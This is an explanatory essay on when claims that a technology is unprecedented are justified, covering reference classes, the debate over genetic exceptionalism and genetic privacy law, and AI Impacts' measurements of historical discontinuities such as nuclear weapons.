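# When Claims That a Technology Is Unprecedented Are Justified

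## What it means to call a technology exceptional

Exceptionalism, in arguments about technology, is the view that something differs so much from comparable things that it needs its own rules, ethics or institutions. People have taken this view of nuclear weapons, genetic information, the internet and artificial intelligence (AI). They have also taken it of HIV, though HIV is not a technology. Their opponents answer that the new thing resembles older things closely enough for existing law and ethics to cover it.

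The word "exceptionalism" comes from politics. The legal scholar Alice Ristroph writes in *Exceptionalism Everywhere* that the phrase "American exceptionalism" seems to have started in a quarrel between American and Soviet Communists. The Americans thought rapid economic growth would delay the revolution in their country, and the Soviets scorned the idea.

Ristroph also offers the most exact definition. She says that calling something exceptional means naming a category, asserting what is normal within it, and claiming that one member departs from that norm but still belongs to the category. A peach the size of a house is an exceptional peach, but a steak is not an exceptional fruit, because it is not a fruit. A thing can also be distinctive without being exceptional. Everyone's fingerprints differ, but a set would be exceptional only if it broke the usual pattern, for example by having straight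 lines and sharp angles instead of loops and swirls. Ristroph separates exceptionality, a property that a thing may have, from exceptionalism, a belief about that property and the practices people build on it. A legislature can therefore practise internet exceptionalism whether or not the internet is exceptional.

### How the word spread

Ronald Bayer, a public health scholar, introduced the term "exceptionalism" to health policy in a 1991 article on HIV in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. By the end of the decade bioethicists were applying it to genetic tests, and later to brain science. Internet lawyers were using it by 2002, and Wu (2011) asked in *Is Internet Exceptionalism Dead?* whether the idea was outdated. The term was then applied to AI. *The Myth of AI Exceptionalism* defines it as the belief that AI is a break from all earlier technologies, and rejects that belief.

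Nuclear weapons are the oldest case. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt. The American Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 envisioned countries conceding sovereignty in a way that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) calls unprecedented.

The dispute over HIV was about testing. After a blood test became available in 1985, American policy came to require counselling and written consent, which doctors did not need for other blood tests. Effective drugs arrived in the mid-1990s, critics pressed for routine testing, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended it in 2006.

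Scholars in the early 1990s feared that the genome held "toxic knowledge", and some concluded that genetic tests needed different oversight from other laboratory tests. *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them* reports that the case for different oversight grew weaker as scientists learned more about the tests' uses and limits.

A judge in 1996 called the internet "a unique and wholly new medium of worldwide human communication", and lawyers later disputed whether ordinary liability and jurisdiction rules could govern it. *The Third Wave of Internet Exceptionalism* (Eric Goldman, 2009) describes how legislators meanwhile wrote special rules for the internet, some more lenient than those for older media and some harsher.

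*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the AI developer Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which refers to "non-human entities whose capabilities may come to rival or exceed our own". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread and come under control much as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

### Three claims in one argument

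An argument for giving a technology special treatment contains three claims, though the people who make it seldom separate them. The difference claim is that the technology is unlike comparable ones. The failure claim is that existing rules therefore give bad or unworkable results for it. The remedy claim is that some particular special treatment would work better.

The split is easiest to see in someone who denies all three. David Post (2002) disputes such a view in *Against “Against Cyberanarchy”*. By his summary, the American lawyer Jack Goldsmith argued in 1998 that activity on the internet is "functionally identical" to cross-border dealings by mail or telephone, that the "settled principles" of international law can handle it, and that it needs no special provision.

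The difference claim can be true while the other two are false. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues describe a logistics company whose managers rated a project in the Czech Republic ten out of ten for uniqueness. The project was to install a standard warehouse software package that the company had already installed in nearly 1,000 other places. The project manager explained, correctly, that nobody had used it in the Czech Republic before. But the earlier installations still provided plenty of evidence about cost and timing, so the failure claim was false, and the company had no reason to plan the job as though it were the first of its kind.

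*Politics by Automatic Means?* describes the same slide in discussions of AI, from the premise that AI is unlike any previous technology to the conclusion that older ways of thinking about technology no longer apply. A critic can accept such a premise and still reject the conclusion. *Novel Neurorights* does roughly this with "neurorights", a proposed class of rights meant to protect people from the misuse of brain technology. It argues that most of them are variations on rights to the person and that nobody has demonstrated the need for a new class.

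Legislators sometimes treat a technology as exceptional without showing that existing rules fail for it. In 2005 a Texas website, Live-shot.com, offered paying customers remote control of a gun on a game farm, with an employee on hand to override them. The owners intended it for people who could not otherwise hunt, such as paraplegics. More than three dozen states banned the practice, and California also banned internet fishing. Internet hunting did differ from ordinary hunting, but according to Goldman the regulators never explained why shooting an animal online is more objectionable than shooting it in person. A California senator, Debra Bowen, complained that internet hunting takes no skill. If skill is what makes hunting tolerable, then rules written for hunters in the field would not work for internet hunting. But someone still had to make that argument, and it might also have counted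 against much ordinary hunting.

Special treatment can be lenient as well as strict. Section 230, an American statute of the mid-1990s, shields online providers from liability for most material that other people post, even where an offline publisher of the same content would have no such protection. The proposed exemption of generative AI from copyright, on the ground that its copying is fair use, would also be lenient. Atkinson attacks the difference claim behind this proposal in *Unfair Learning*, arguing that every argument for the exemption applies at least as well to human beings, who do not enjoy it.

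### Four ways of being new

A technology can be new in several ways, which support different conclusions. It is new in kind when nothing earlier in its category did what it does or worked the way it works. It is new in degree when it does a familiar thing more cheaply, widely or accurately. It is new in speed when it improves or spreads faster than its predecessors, and new in consequence when its effects, especially the worst ones, are greater than theirs.

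Post's case that the internet is exceptional rests largely on differences of degree. He points out that an offer to sell something online can go out to several million people almost instantly and at almost no extra cost, and that each of them can store, translate and answer it just as cheaply. Letters and telephones partly did some of this, but never all of it together. People can argue for a long time about whether enough differences of degree add up to a difference in kind, but for practical purposes they need not settle that question, and it matters more which rule the difference disrupts.

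Nuclear weapons were new in kind because they drew their energy from the atomic nucleus instead of chemical explosives, but they come up in arguments about AI because of their consequences. Research reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* often cites them as the closest historical case of harm on a global scale. The review also lists the speed of AI progress as one of the differences between the two technologies.

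A technology that is new in kind may not fit existing legal definitions. A statute may not make clear, for example, whether to treat it as a publisher or as a carrier of other people's messages. Novelty in degree can undermine rules based on an unstated assumption that something is difficult or expensive, as a privacy rule may have depended on the labour of copying paper files. Rapid change strains procedures that take years. If the worst case is bad enough, the usual practice of legislating only after an accident becomes harder to defend.

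### Why "unprecedented" is always relative

A reference class is the set of earlier cases used to judge what to expect from a new one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once planned a textbook with several colleagues, who agreed that it would take about two years. He then asked the one member with long experience of textbooks how long such books usually took. The expert could recall none that had taken less than seven years, and said that about 40 percent were never finished. The group carried on anyway, because the forecast "seemed unreal", and finished eight years later. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) uses the story to show how easily people set a reference class aside when their own project feels different.

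Whether something is unprecedented depends on the class of events it is compared with. Any event is unique if it is described by its exact date, place and participants, but an event described as "people adopt a new tool" has happened thousands of times. A high-speed rail line in California would be the first in the state and one of dozens in the world. Someone from a company that helped invent mobile texting called it a truly unique project, until others in the room mentioned the telegraph, the telephone and the fax machine.

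So it is as easy to conclude that a technology has precedents as that it has none. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with both nuclear weapons and the Industrial Revolution. It recommends global controls on catastrophic risk under the first comparison, and a more gradual adaptation of work and the economy under the second. It adds that "no true singularities exist", since societies eventually learned to govern printing, industry and the internet. This is true at that level of description, but it proves little, because a list of past transitions can only include those that people survived to write about.

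The choice of reference class can change an estimate dramatically, as *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* notes, and finite data do not generally identify one class as the right one. The choice therefore needs a reason, and the best reason is that the members share the features on which the answer depends. In 2004 a Swedish official had to estimate the cost of decommissioning the country's nuclear plants, when no other country had carried out such a programme. He proposed using the cost risks of roads, bridges, tunnels and rail lines as a minimum, and adjusting upwards as more became known. Although these projects provided no information about reactors, they showed how far large public works overrun their budgets, which was most of what he needed to know.

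### What would count as evidence

An observation is evidence that a thing is exceptional only if it is more likely when the thing is exceptional than when it is not. Write X for "the thing is exceptional" and E for the observation. Then

odds of X after seeing E = odds of X before × P(E given X) / P(E given not X).

If the fraction at the end, the likelihood ratio, equals 1, the observation changes nothing.

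A manager's belief that a project is unique is weak evidence that it is. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. For 59 projects, or 27 percent, the score was seven or more out of ten. The researchers compared those 59 with 6,219 other projects and found that each had a similar predecessor in the same organisation or industry. Managers of projects that are not unique therefore give such scores at least 27 percent of the time. Even if managers of truly unique projects always do so, a high score multiplies the odds that a project is unique by at most 1/0.27, or about 3.7. Someone who thought that one project in a hundred was unique should therefore put the chance at less than four in a hundred after seeing a high score.

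The calculation depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as similar, and under a loose enough standard anything has a precedent. IT projects are also not technologies. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect people's sense of novelty to be much more reliable for technologies. Sales claims are worse evidence than sincere impressions, because a seller gains by calling a product new whether or not it is.

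Wrongly believing that a project is unique may also be costly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that each extra point on a ten-point scale of perceived uniqueness was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher, though they found no such link with delays. *The Uniqueness Trap* treats the belief in uniqueness as the cause of the overruns, which a correlation alone cannot establish.

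### When the label appears

The label "exceptionalism" is also weak evidence about whether a technology is exceptional. In *The Role of Exceptionalism in the Evolution of Bioethical Regulation*, Shevchenko and Zhavoronkov found that the label usually appears in bioethics after strict special rules already exist and critics have begun to attack them as obsolete. A research group at the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, published special principles for genetic screening in 1972, but "genetic exceptionalism" became a subject of debate only in the late 1990s. In law, too, the word is most often a criticism, by Ristroph's account, though some people use it proudly of themselves, including Post, who calls himself "an unrepentant Exceptionalist". AI may not fit the pattern as well. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Against AI Exceptionalism* (2026) applies the label to writers who object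 to AI-assisted prose, and that dispute concerns authorship, not old regulations.

Because people apply the label late, a list of past exceptionalisms is a biased sample. Special rules that nobody minds rarely get called exceptionalism, so the list will contain too many that people came to regret. A critic cannot infer from it that the next claim is probably wrong. Shevchenko and Zhavoronkov themselves think exceptionalism is useful early on, as a precaution while a field is unfamiliar. They think it later does more harm than good, and that particular exceptions within ordinary rules should replace it.

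Anyone testing a claim that a technology is exceptional should first state the claim, including its reference class and the rule that is supposed to fail. Goldman asks this of regulators, and *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them* asks it of everyone who calls medical AI exceptional, including its own author. The next step is to compare each supposedly unique property with its closest familiar equivalent, as people did in the debate about genetic information. If a difference survives, it should be measured against the earlier trend, and the case of nuclear weapons shows how far even a very large physical break does or does not lead to new institutions. Then one applies the existing rules to concrete cases, as the internet lawyers did, and, if the rules fail, decides how long the special ones should last, as health officials had to do with HIV. The last step is to check whether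 the people who agree about all this reached their views separately or took them from one another. Claims about AI and its risks require the same steps.

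## Comparing with the nearest familiar case: genetic information

In a nearest-case comparison, a property can justify a special rule only if the closest familiar thing lacks it and the rule depends on it. Genetic information is a good case to examine because both sides wrote down their reasons in detail and nearly every American state passed laws on it.

### The future diary

*The Genetic Privacy Act and Commentary* (Annas, Glantz and Roche, 1995) made the fullest case for special treatment. It presented a draft federal law and likened DNA to a "coded probabilistic future diary". Unlike an ordinary diary, which its owner wrote about the past and can lock away, DNA describes part of a person's likely future in a code that the person has never read. A stranger with a sample could therefore learn about risks of cancer or dementia that the person knows nothing about.

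The lawyers had other reasons. A genetic result carries information about parents, siblings and children. DNA is stable, so a laboratory that keeps a sample can learn more from it as the science improves. Governments have used genetic information, much of it false, to persecute people they considered unfit. The draft would have required written permission before anyone collected or analysed an identifiable sample for genetic purposes, with exceptions for police identification. It would also have given people the right to have their samples destroyed. Annas and colleagues worried even about hair on a barber's floor and saliva on a licked stamp.

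They did not claim that genes settle a person's fate. Annas himself warned against that idea, as Street (2005) notes in *Report on Genetic Information in the Context of Genetic Exceptionalism*, a review written for an Oregon advisory committee. Oregon passed a genetic privacy law in 1995, and its findings follow the Boston draft almost word for word. By 2007, 48 states had restricted health insurers' use of genetic information, according to Sarata (2008) in *Genetic Exceptionalism*, a briefing for Congress.

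### Taking the properties one at a time

Starting in 1991, Thomas Murray led a task force on genetic information and insurance for the Human Genome Project. In *Is Genetic Exceptionalism Past Its Sell-By Date?*, he writes that the group set out to show how genetic information differed from other health information and "failed." Its members considered each argument for uniqueness as it applied to health insurance, and none convinced them. Murray later coined the phrase "genetic exceptionalism" for the view he had come to reject.

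Prediction is the property of genetic information that is easiest to find in other medical information. High cholesterol and high blood pressure predict heart disease, and doctors measure both routinely. A positive HIV test predicts AIDS without treatment, and a positive tuberculin skin test indicates a raised risk of active tuberculosis. As with genetic information, a stranger might learn of an HIV infection before the person who has it, since people can carry the virus for years without suspecting it.

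Genetic results also reveal information about relatives, and this feature is harder to find in other medical information. Street's examples include tuberculosis, where one person's positive test suggests a risk to the whole family, and a pregnant woman's HIV infection, which bears on her child and the child's father. But a tuberculosis result concerns relatives because they share a house, so a sister who emigrated twenty years ago can ignore it. If the result is a harmful inherited variant of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer, she has about an even chance of carrying it wherever she lives. Family history is a much closer match than infection, because breast cancer in a mother and an aunt also bears on the emigrant sister's risk, and doctors have recorded family history in ordinary medical records for generations.

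Stigma attaches to HIV, mental illness and alcoholism at least as strongly as to most genetic results. The history of eugenics is a more serious concern. More than thirty American states once had eugenic legislation, as Suter (2001) points out in *The Allure and Peril of Genetics Exceptionalism*. But the first sterilisation law dates from 1907, decades before anyone could test DNA, and officials relied on diagnoses, institutional records and pedigrees. That history is a reason to protect psychiatric records and family histories, yet Oregon's law defined genetic information as the result of a genetic test and expressly excluded family history.

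Of the claimed differences, the one about stored samples holds up best, though it is a difference of degree, if a large one. A laboratory can test old blood for a newly discovered virus, but the DNA in the same tube may eventually yield results on thousands of conditions.

Almost anything can be made to look ordinary if each of its properties is matched to a different familiar case, as when genetic information is compared with cholesterol for one property, tuberculosis for another and HIV for a third. Sarata makes roughly this point when she says that little other medical information has all the claimed characteristics of genetic information together. A better test is to compare it with a single familiar thing that has most of them. Family history comes close, since it predicts disease, concerns relatives, can carry stigma and cannot be changed. But it does not come with a sample that a laboratory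 can read again later, and it cannot be used to identify someone from a hair. A special rule for genetic information would have to be justified by those two differences, and most of the rules that states passed were about insurance and employment, where neither matters much.

### Huntington's disease and a common variant

The category "genetic" also covers very different things. A mutation in one gene causes Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder. Street's report puts the risk at 50 percent for someone with one affected parent and 100 percent for someone with the mutation. In an invented but typical example of a common variant, 30 percent of people carry it, and it raises the lifetime risk of some disease from 10 to 12 percent. The average risk before testing is then 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 10 = 10.6 percent.

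| | Risk before the test | Risk if the test is positive | Risk if it is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huntington's, one affected parent | 50% | 100% | about 0% |
| Invented common variant | 10.6% | 12% | 10% |

If 1,000 people take the test for the common variant, 36 of the 300 carriers will get the disease, and so will 70 of the 700 non-carriers. So 88 percent of carriers never get the disease, and about two-thirds of the people who do get it tested negative. For many diseases, an insurer would learn more about an applicant's risk by asking whether they smoke.

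The 50 percent in the first row comes from family history alone. So a law that restricts only the use of DNA results protects someone whose risk has gone from 10.6 to 12 percent, but not someone who has a 50 percent chance of Huntington's because a parent was diagnosed with it. Rothstein, in *Genetic Exceptionalism and Legislative Pragmatism*, found this gap in a Texas statute. New Jersey's law covered inherited characteristics in general, which includes much of everyday medicine because family history bears on most common chronic diseases. Rothstein thinks no definition avoids the problem, because nearly all disorders have both genetic and environmental causes. Even in phenylketonuria, a classic single-gene disease, diet determines whether the disease does harm.

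It would be better to divide tests by the features that make them risky than by whether they are genetic. Green and Botkin (2003), in *"Genetic Exceptionalism" in Medicine*, found no clear and significant distinction between genetic and other tests that would justify clinicians treating them differently. They proposed rating any predictive test of a healthy person on four scales, which Street reproduces: how stigmatising the information is, how much it affects other people, whether anything can be done about the predicted disease, and how hard the result is to interpret. On this scheme, a test for HIV infection calls for special care, as do genetic tests for Huntington's and inherited breast cancer. Tests for glucose, cholesterol and thyroid function need only the usual precautions, and so, perhaps, does a genetic test for suspected hereditary haemochromatosis, a treatable disorder in which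 the body stores too much iron.

Patients seem to sort information in a similar way. Sarata describes a 2007 study in which focus groups with 46 members of an American health plan did not regard genetic information as inherently special, but wanted protection for any medical information that could expose them to stigma or discrimination. This is some evidence against the common argument that the law must treat genetic information as special because everyone already does, though 46 people from one plan do not represent the public.

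### The people a genetic law leaves out

The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Is genetic information truly ‘exceptional’?* illustrates the fairness objection with two equally ill cancer patients, one whose cancer has a known genetic link and one whose cancer has none. A dedicated genetic statute protects only the first, although an insurer has the same motive to avoid both. The Commission therefore advised Australia against a single genetic privacy act and recommended changes to the general laws on privacy, discrimination and research.

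Suter also argues that a law forbidding discrimination only on genetic grounds helps poor people and minorities least. Genetic risks occur at all income levels, but these groups face more than their share of environmental risks, such as pollution. She thinks the belief that genetic information is unique survived such objections because the public, journalists, scientists and legislators kept reinforcing it in one another.

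A supporter of genetic laws can reply that a law that leaves some people out should be extended to them rather than withheld from those it helps. Rothstein accepts a version of this argument. He says general medical privacy laws are very hard to pass, so a genetic one may be worth having if it meets a demonstrated need, causes no side effects, does not delay something better, and is not mistaken for a full solution. Many of the state laws failed at least one of these conditions. Until 2001, Oregon's law made a person's DNA sample their property, which stopped researchers from using stored tissue without fresh consent. More than thirty states banned genetic discrimination in employment, but all except two of them still let employers demand an applicant's complete medical records after a conditional job offer. Hospitals could seldom separate the genetic information from the rest, so employers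 received information they were forbidden to use.

### Did the predicted harms occur?

One predicted harm was psychological. The ε4 variant of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, although some people with two copies never develop the disease and some with none do. In the 1990s, expert groups advised against testing healthy people because they feared the emotional effect of a result that nobody could act on.

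The REVEAL trial tested this fear. Robert Green (not the Green of Green and Botkin), Roberts and colleagues describe it in *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (2009). They randomly assigned 162 healthy adults, each with a parent who had Alzheimer's, to two groups. In one group, 111 people learned their genotype and the risk that went with it. In the other, 51 people saw only charts of risk by age, sex and family history. Because both groups received a family-history estimate, the trial is itself a nearest-case comparison, measuring what a genetic result adds to that estimate.

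Being told added almost nothing to their distress. Over the following year, anxiety averaged 4.5 points out of 63 among those told and 4.4 among the others. Depression averaged 8.8 and 8.7 out of 60, and distress about the test averaged 6.9 and 7.5 out of 75. The researchers considered a difference of five points clinically meaningful, and the confidence intervals for anxiety and depression excluded a difference that large.

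Bad news did have some effect. Test-related distress averaged 8.5 among people who learned they carried ε4 and 4.8 among those who learned they did not. At six weeks the carriers scored 9.4, compared with 6.7 for people who had not learned their genotype. The confidence interval for that gap, −1.2 to 6.5, was too wide to exclude a meaningful difference, but the gap had disappeared by six months.

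The volunteers were not typical, however. They averaged nearly seventeen years of education, more than nine in ten were white, and the researchers had screened out people with high anxiety or depression scores. All of them had counselling. The trial was also too small to rule out rare but serious harm. Nobody attributed a serious psychological problem to the disclosure, but with 111 people the true rate could still be almost 3 percent. The result is good evidence for disclosure by a counsellor to people who ask for it, but much weaker evidence about results emailed by a testing company.

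Later work mostly agrees. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer’s Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* summarises a review of studies up to 2018, most of them from REVEAL, which found little effect on anxiety or depression. But some people who learned their APOE status rated their own memory lower and did worse on memory tests, a harm that mood questionnaires would miss. A larger trial, *CONNECT4 APOE*, gave 598 adults their results by telephone or video and found no significant difference between the two. Everyone in the trial learned their genotype, so it cannot show whether telling people is harmful.

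Meanwhile, the reason for the old advice has weakened. *CONNECT 4 APOE* (Bradbury, Egleston and colleagues, 2025) reports that APOE testing is now commonplace for patients considering the new anti-amyloid drugs for Alzheimer's, because ε4 carriers run a higher risk of side effects. The gene hasn't changed since the 1990s, but a result can now inform a treatment decision, so the test belongs at a different point on Green and Botkin's third scale. A law written around the word "genetic" would still treat the test the same way.

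The other predicted harm was discrimination. Rothstein wrote in 2005 that extremely few cases had been reported in employment, and Street describes the evidence as rare and anecdotal. Reported cases are probably an undercount, since applicants rejected after an employer reads their medical files may never learn why. Many people at risk had also avoided testing, so employers and insurers had little genetic information to use against them. Rothstein thinks fear of discrimination itself did harm by keeping people from tests that might have helped them. If so, a law could help by reassuring people even where discrimination was rare, provided the reassurance was true.

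### What the 2008 Act covers

Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in 2008. It bars health insurers from requiring genetic tests or using genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge. Employers with fifteen or more workers may not use such information in hiring, firing or promotion and, with some exceptions, may not ask for it. Congress took the broad definition, so the Act covers relatives' test results and family history as well as a person's own tests. It therefore protects the child of a Huntington's patient, which the Texas statute did not do.

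GINA's protection stops when the disease appears. A healthy woman with a BRCA1 mutation can rely on the Act, but once she has breast cancer she must turn to other laws, as would a woman with breast cancer who doesn't have the mutation. The Act also doesn't cover life, disability or long-term-care insurance. *Everything You Never Wanted to Know About Your Genes* (Berdik and Jahnke, 2007) reports that Annas considered the bill a watered-down version of the Boston draft.

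In health insurance, a general law soon went further. Since 2014, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 has barred most health insurers from refusing people or charging them more because of their health, whatever its cause. This is close to the first recommendation of Murray's task force, that no information about past, present or future health should be used to deny anyone health coverage. Rothstein had feared that genetic laws might delay better ones, but in this case that did not happen. No comparable general law followed for life insurance.

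Insurers have an argument for the omission that does not depend on prejudice. Suppose a policy pays $100,000 if the holder develops a disease, and ignore interest and administrative costs. For a person with one parent affected by Huntington's, the break-even price is $50,000. If customers can take the test in private, those with the mutation will buy at that price, those without it will not, and the insurer will lose $50,000 on every policy. With the invented common variant, the break-even price is $10,600 and carriers cost $12,000 on average, so the insurer loses $1,400 on each carrier, which it could cover by raising prices a little. In one American study, ε4 carriers were more likely than non-carriers to plan to buy long-term-care insurance, which is some evidence that people do respond this way.

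Countries set different limits on life insurers' use of genetic test results. British insurers follow a code, agreed with the government, that lets them ask for a predictive genetic result only for Huntington's disease, and only on life policies above £500,000. These limits reflect how strongly the test predicts disease and how much money is at stake. Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 makes it a crime to demand a genetic test or its result as a condition of a contract, including insurance. But it defines a genetic test as an analysis of DNA, RNA or chromosomes, so a Canadian insurer may still ask whether an applicant's parent had Huntington's. The Australian government announced in September 2024 that it would ban life insurers from using adverse predictive genetic results. Until then, only an industry moratorium had restricted their use, and only for policies below certain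 sums.

### Genomic contextualism

By 2019 few bioethicists defended the view that genetic information always needs its own rules. Garrison and three colleagues proposed "genomic contextualism" instead. They argued that genomic tests share features with other medical tests but also combine features in ways that sometimes matter. A special policy can therefore be right for one use of genetic information and pointless for another. *Contextual Exceptionalism After Death* extends the idea to all health data. It compares a test for inherited heart disease with an HIV test. Both predict future illness, but only the heart disease test can turn up incidental findings, and only the HIV test is likely to make sexual partners shun someone.

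Murray welcomed the proposal and agreed that the phrase he had coined should be retired. He would say only that genomic information is like other information in some ways and unlike it in others, which, he admits, "doesn't sound particularly profound". The comparison becomes useful when it is applied to a specific decision. If a newborn has a BRCA1 mutation, the link to relatives is critical because the mother may have it too and can get checked. The same link hardly matters when an insurer wants to deny a woman cover for breast cancer treatment. Holland's *Genomic contextualism* applies the idea to genetic counselling, where routine testing has made it harder to give every genetic result special handling.

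The claim that genetic information is different is strongest for consumer databases. In 2018 California police identified the Golden State Killer, a murderer they had sought for decades, by comparing crime-scene DNA with profiles on a genealogy website. They found distant relatives and worked through the family tree to a man who had never uploaded his own DNA. Police could not have done this with a fingerprint database, the nearest familiar case, because fingerprints can identify the person who left them but not that person's relatives.

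The comparison goes differently for leaks. Any network that links people can expose many of them through a few accounts. In 2023 hackers used reused passwords to get into about 14,000 accounts at the testing company 23andMe, and through its relative-matching features they took information about some 6.9 million people, nearly 500 for every account. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, about 270,000 Facebook users installed a quiz app and exposed the data of up to 87 million people, more than 300 for every user. Facebook users can delete their accounts and drop their friends, but people cannot end their genetic ties to their relatives. *A contextual integrity approach to genomic information* (2024) concludes that individual consent cannot settle questions about data that people share by birth, and it takes its remedy from the ethics of online data.

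23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and put itself up for sale, along with data on about 15 million customers. A former employee argued on The DNA Exchange, a blog for genetic counsellors, that deleting one's data had become a political decision as well as a personal one. That July, a non-profit led by the company's co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought the business for $305 million and promised to keep its privacy policies. GINA was little help to worried customers because it limits what health insurers and employers may do with genetic information but does not stop a company from selling it.

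Most of what alarmed them could happen with any sensitive records. A failed pharmacy chain or dating service also has a customer database that creditors would like to sell, and a general rule requiring new consent before such a sale would cover all three. But that rule would not protect the relatives of customers who consented. Protecting relatives would require law specific to DNA, such as limits on who may search a database for family matches and for what purpose, and those limits would not affect how a doctor orders an APOE test.

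## Measuring how far a technology breaks with the past

A nearest-case comparison can show that a difference is real, but not how large it is. People who call a technology a leap usually have an earlier rate of progress in mind, and it is often possible to write down that rate and use it to calculate the size of the leap. AI Impacts, a research group, did this for a range of older technologies to learn whether AI was likely to advance in sudden leaps. It calls a leap a discontinuity and measures it by how many years the old trend would have taken to reach the same point.

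The researcher picks a metric, such as the weight of cotton one person can clean in a day, and collects the record values over time. She then fits a straight line or an exponential curve to the records before the new one, and calculates:

size of jump in years = (progress since the last record / earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. In one example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been two units a year. A new development then reaches 800 units. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation is the same but uses doublings instead of units.

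AI Impacts counts jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and calls those of a hundred years or more large. It calls a jump robust only if a researcher judges the earlier trend clear enough to make the departure surprising. This judgment is subjective, but some such filter is necessary because almost any new data point will miss a line drawn through four scattered ones.

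### Explosives by weight and by cost

The strength of an explosive can be measured as the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale in roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons reached around 4,500 in 1945.

The rise from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The rise from 2 to 4,500 is a factor of 2,250, or slightly more than 11 doublings. At 500 years per doubling, that is about 5,600 years of progress in one step.

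Using its own data points, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the bomb jumped ahead by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or by more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend, such as leaving out early gunpowder. A straight line through the rounded figures, at 1.5 units per thousand years, would give three million years. These numbers depend too much on the choice of data and trend to be quoted as facts about the bomb, but in every case the earlier record gave no reason to expect anything like it.

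AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump from conventional to nuclear explosives more to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy than to the chain reaction. Chemists had improved explosives by finding better compounds, but no compound could have closed that gap. In 1939 a physicist could estimate from measured atomic masses how much energy a splitting uranium nucleus releases. No one could have worked out that figure from even a complete history of gunpowder and TNT, so someone who understands how a new technology works may know more about the coming jump than someone with excellent data on past progress.

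The same bombs look different when measured by cost. Just before take-off for the Nagasaki mission, an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, if he knew what his bomb cost, and Sweeney said about $25 million, or roughly $335 million in 2014 money. At that price, an explosion equal to 20,000 tons of TNT cost about $16,800 a ton. Dividing the cost of the whole Manhattan Project among the nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests raises the figure to $111,000 a ton. TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton, and ammonium nitrate, which bomb makers mixed with it, cost about $5,600 for the same energy.

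These data are poor. The bomb's price comes from an anecdote, and the TNT price, from around 1920, covers only the material, not the casing or fuse. There is also no long series of prices from which to calculate a jump. The data support the modest conclusion that the first nuclear weapons were no clear advance in explosive energy per dollar. The advantage may have come later, since a more recent American plan for 3,000 weapons works out at very roughly $400 per ton of TNT equivalent.

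The right metric depends on the claim. A claim about what one aircraft can do to a city should use explosive power per kilogram, because a bomber can carry only a limited weight. At five tons a plane, delivering 20,000 tons of TNT would take 4,000 flights. Cost is the better measure of how much destruction a country can afford.

Anyone who claims a technology is unprecedented should choose the metric before looking at the graphs. If twenty unrelated metrics each have a 5 percent chance of showing a large jump, someone free to pick any of them has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one jump. The figure is lower in practice because metrics for a single technology tend to move together. Critics can also search for a metric, in their case one that shows no jump.

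### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. It found ten events that put some metric more than a century ahead of a clear earlier trend.

| Event | Metric | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
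| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive strength per kilogram | About 7,000 |
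| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump. These jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, which gives a trend about a 1 percent chance of one in any given decade. Though rare, they supplied an average of 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

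These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers started from about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress, some obtained by offering a bounty, and followed up those for which they could find data. They did leave out metrics that somebody could construct just to contain a jump, such as seltzer deliveries to Grace's street. The group treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The bound is loose because some of the trends cover short periods and may have had other jumps outside them. The ten events also amount to fewer than ten independent cases, since four of them set records for getting something across the Atlantic.

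The survey's rates may suit a technology that people already call revolutionary better than lower rates for technology at large, because such a technology is also a selected case. But the people who sent in suggestions mostly knew how the technologies had turned out, and a forecaster does not. Someone who predicts a century's worth of progress within ten years should probably start from a chance of 1 percent or less and go higher only for a specific reason.

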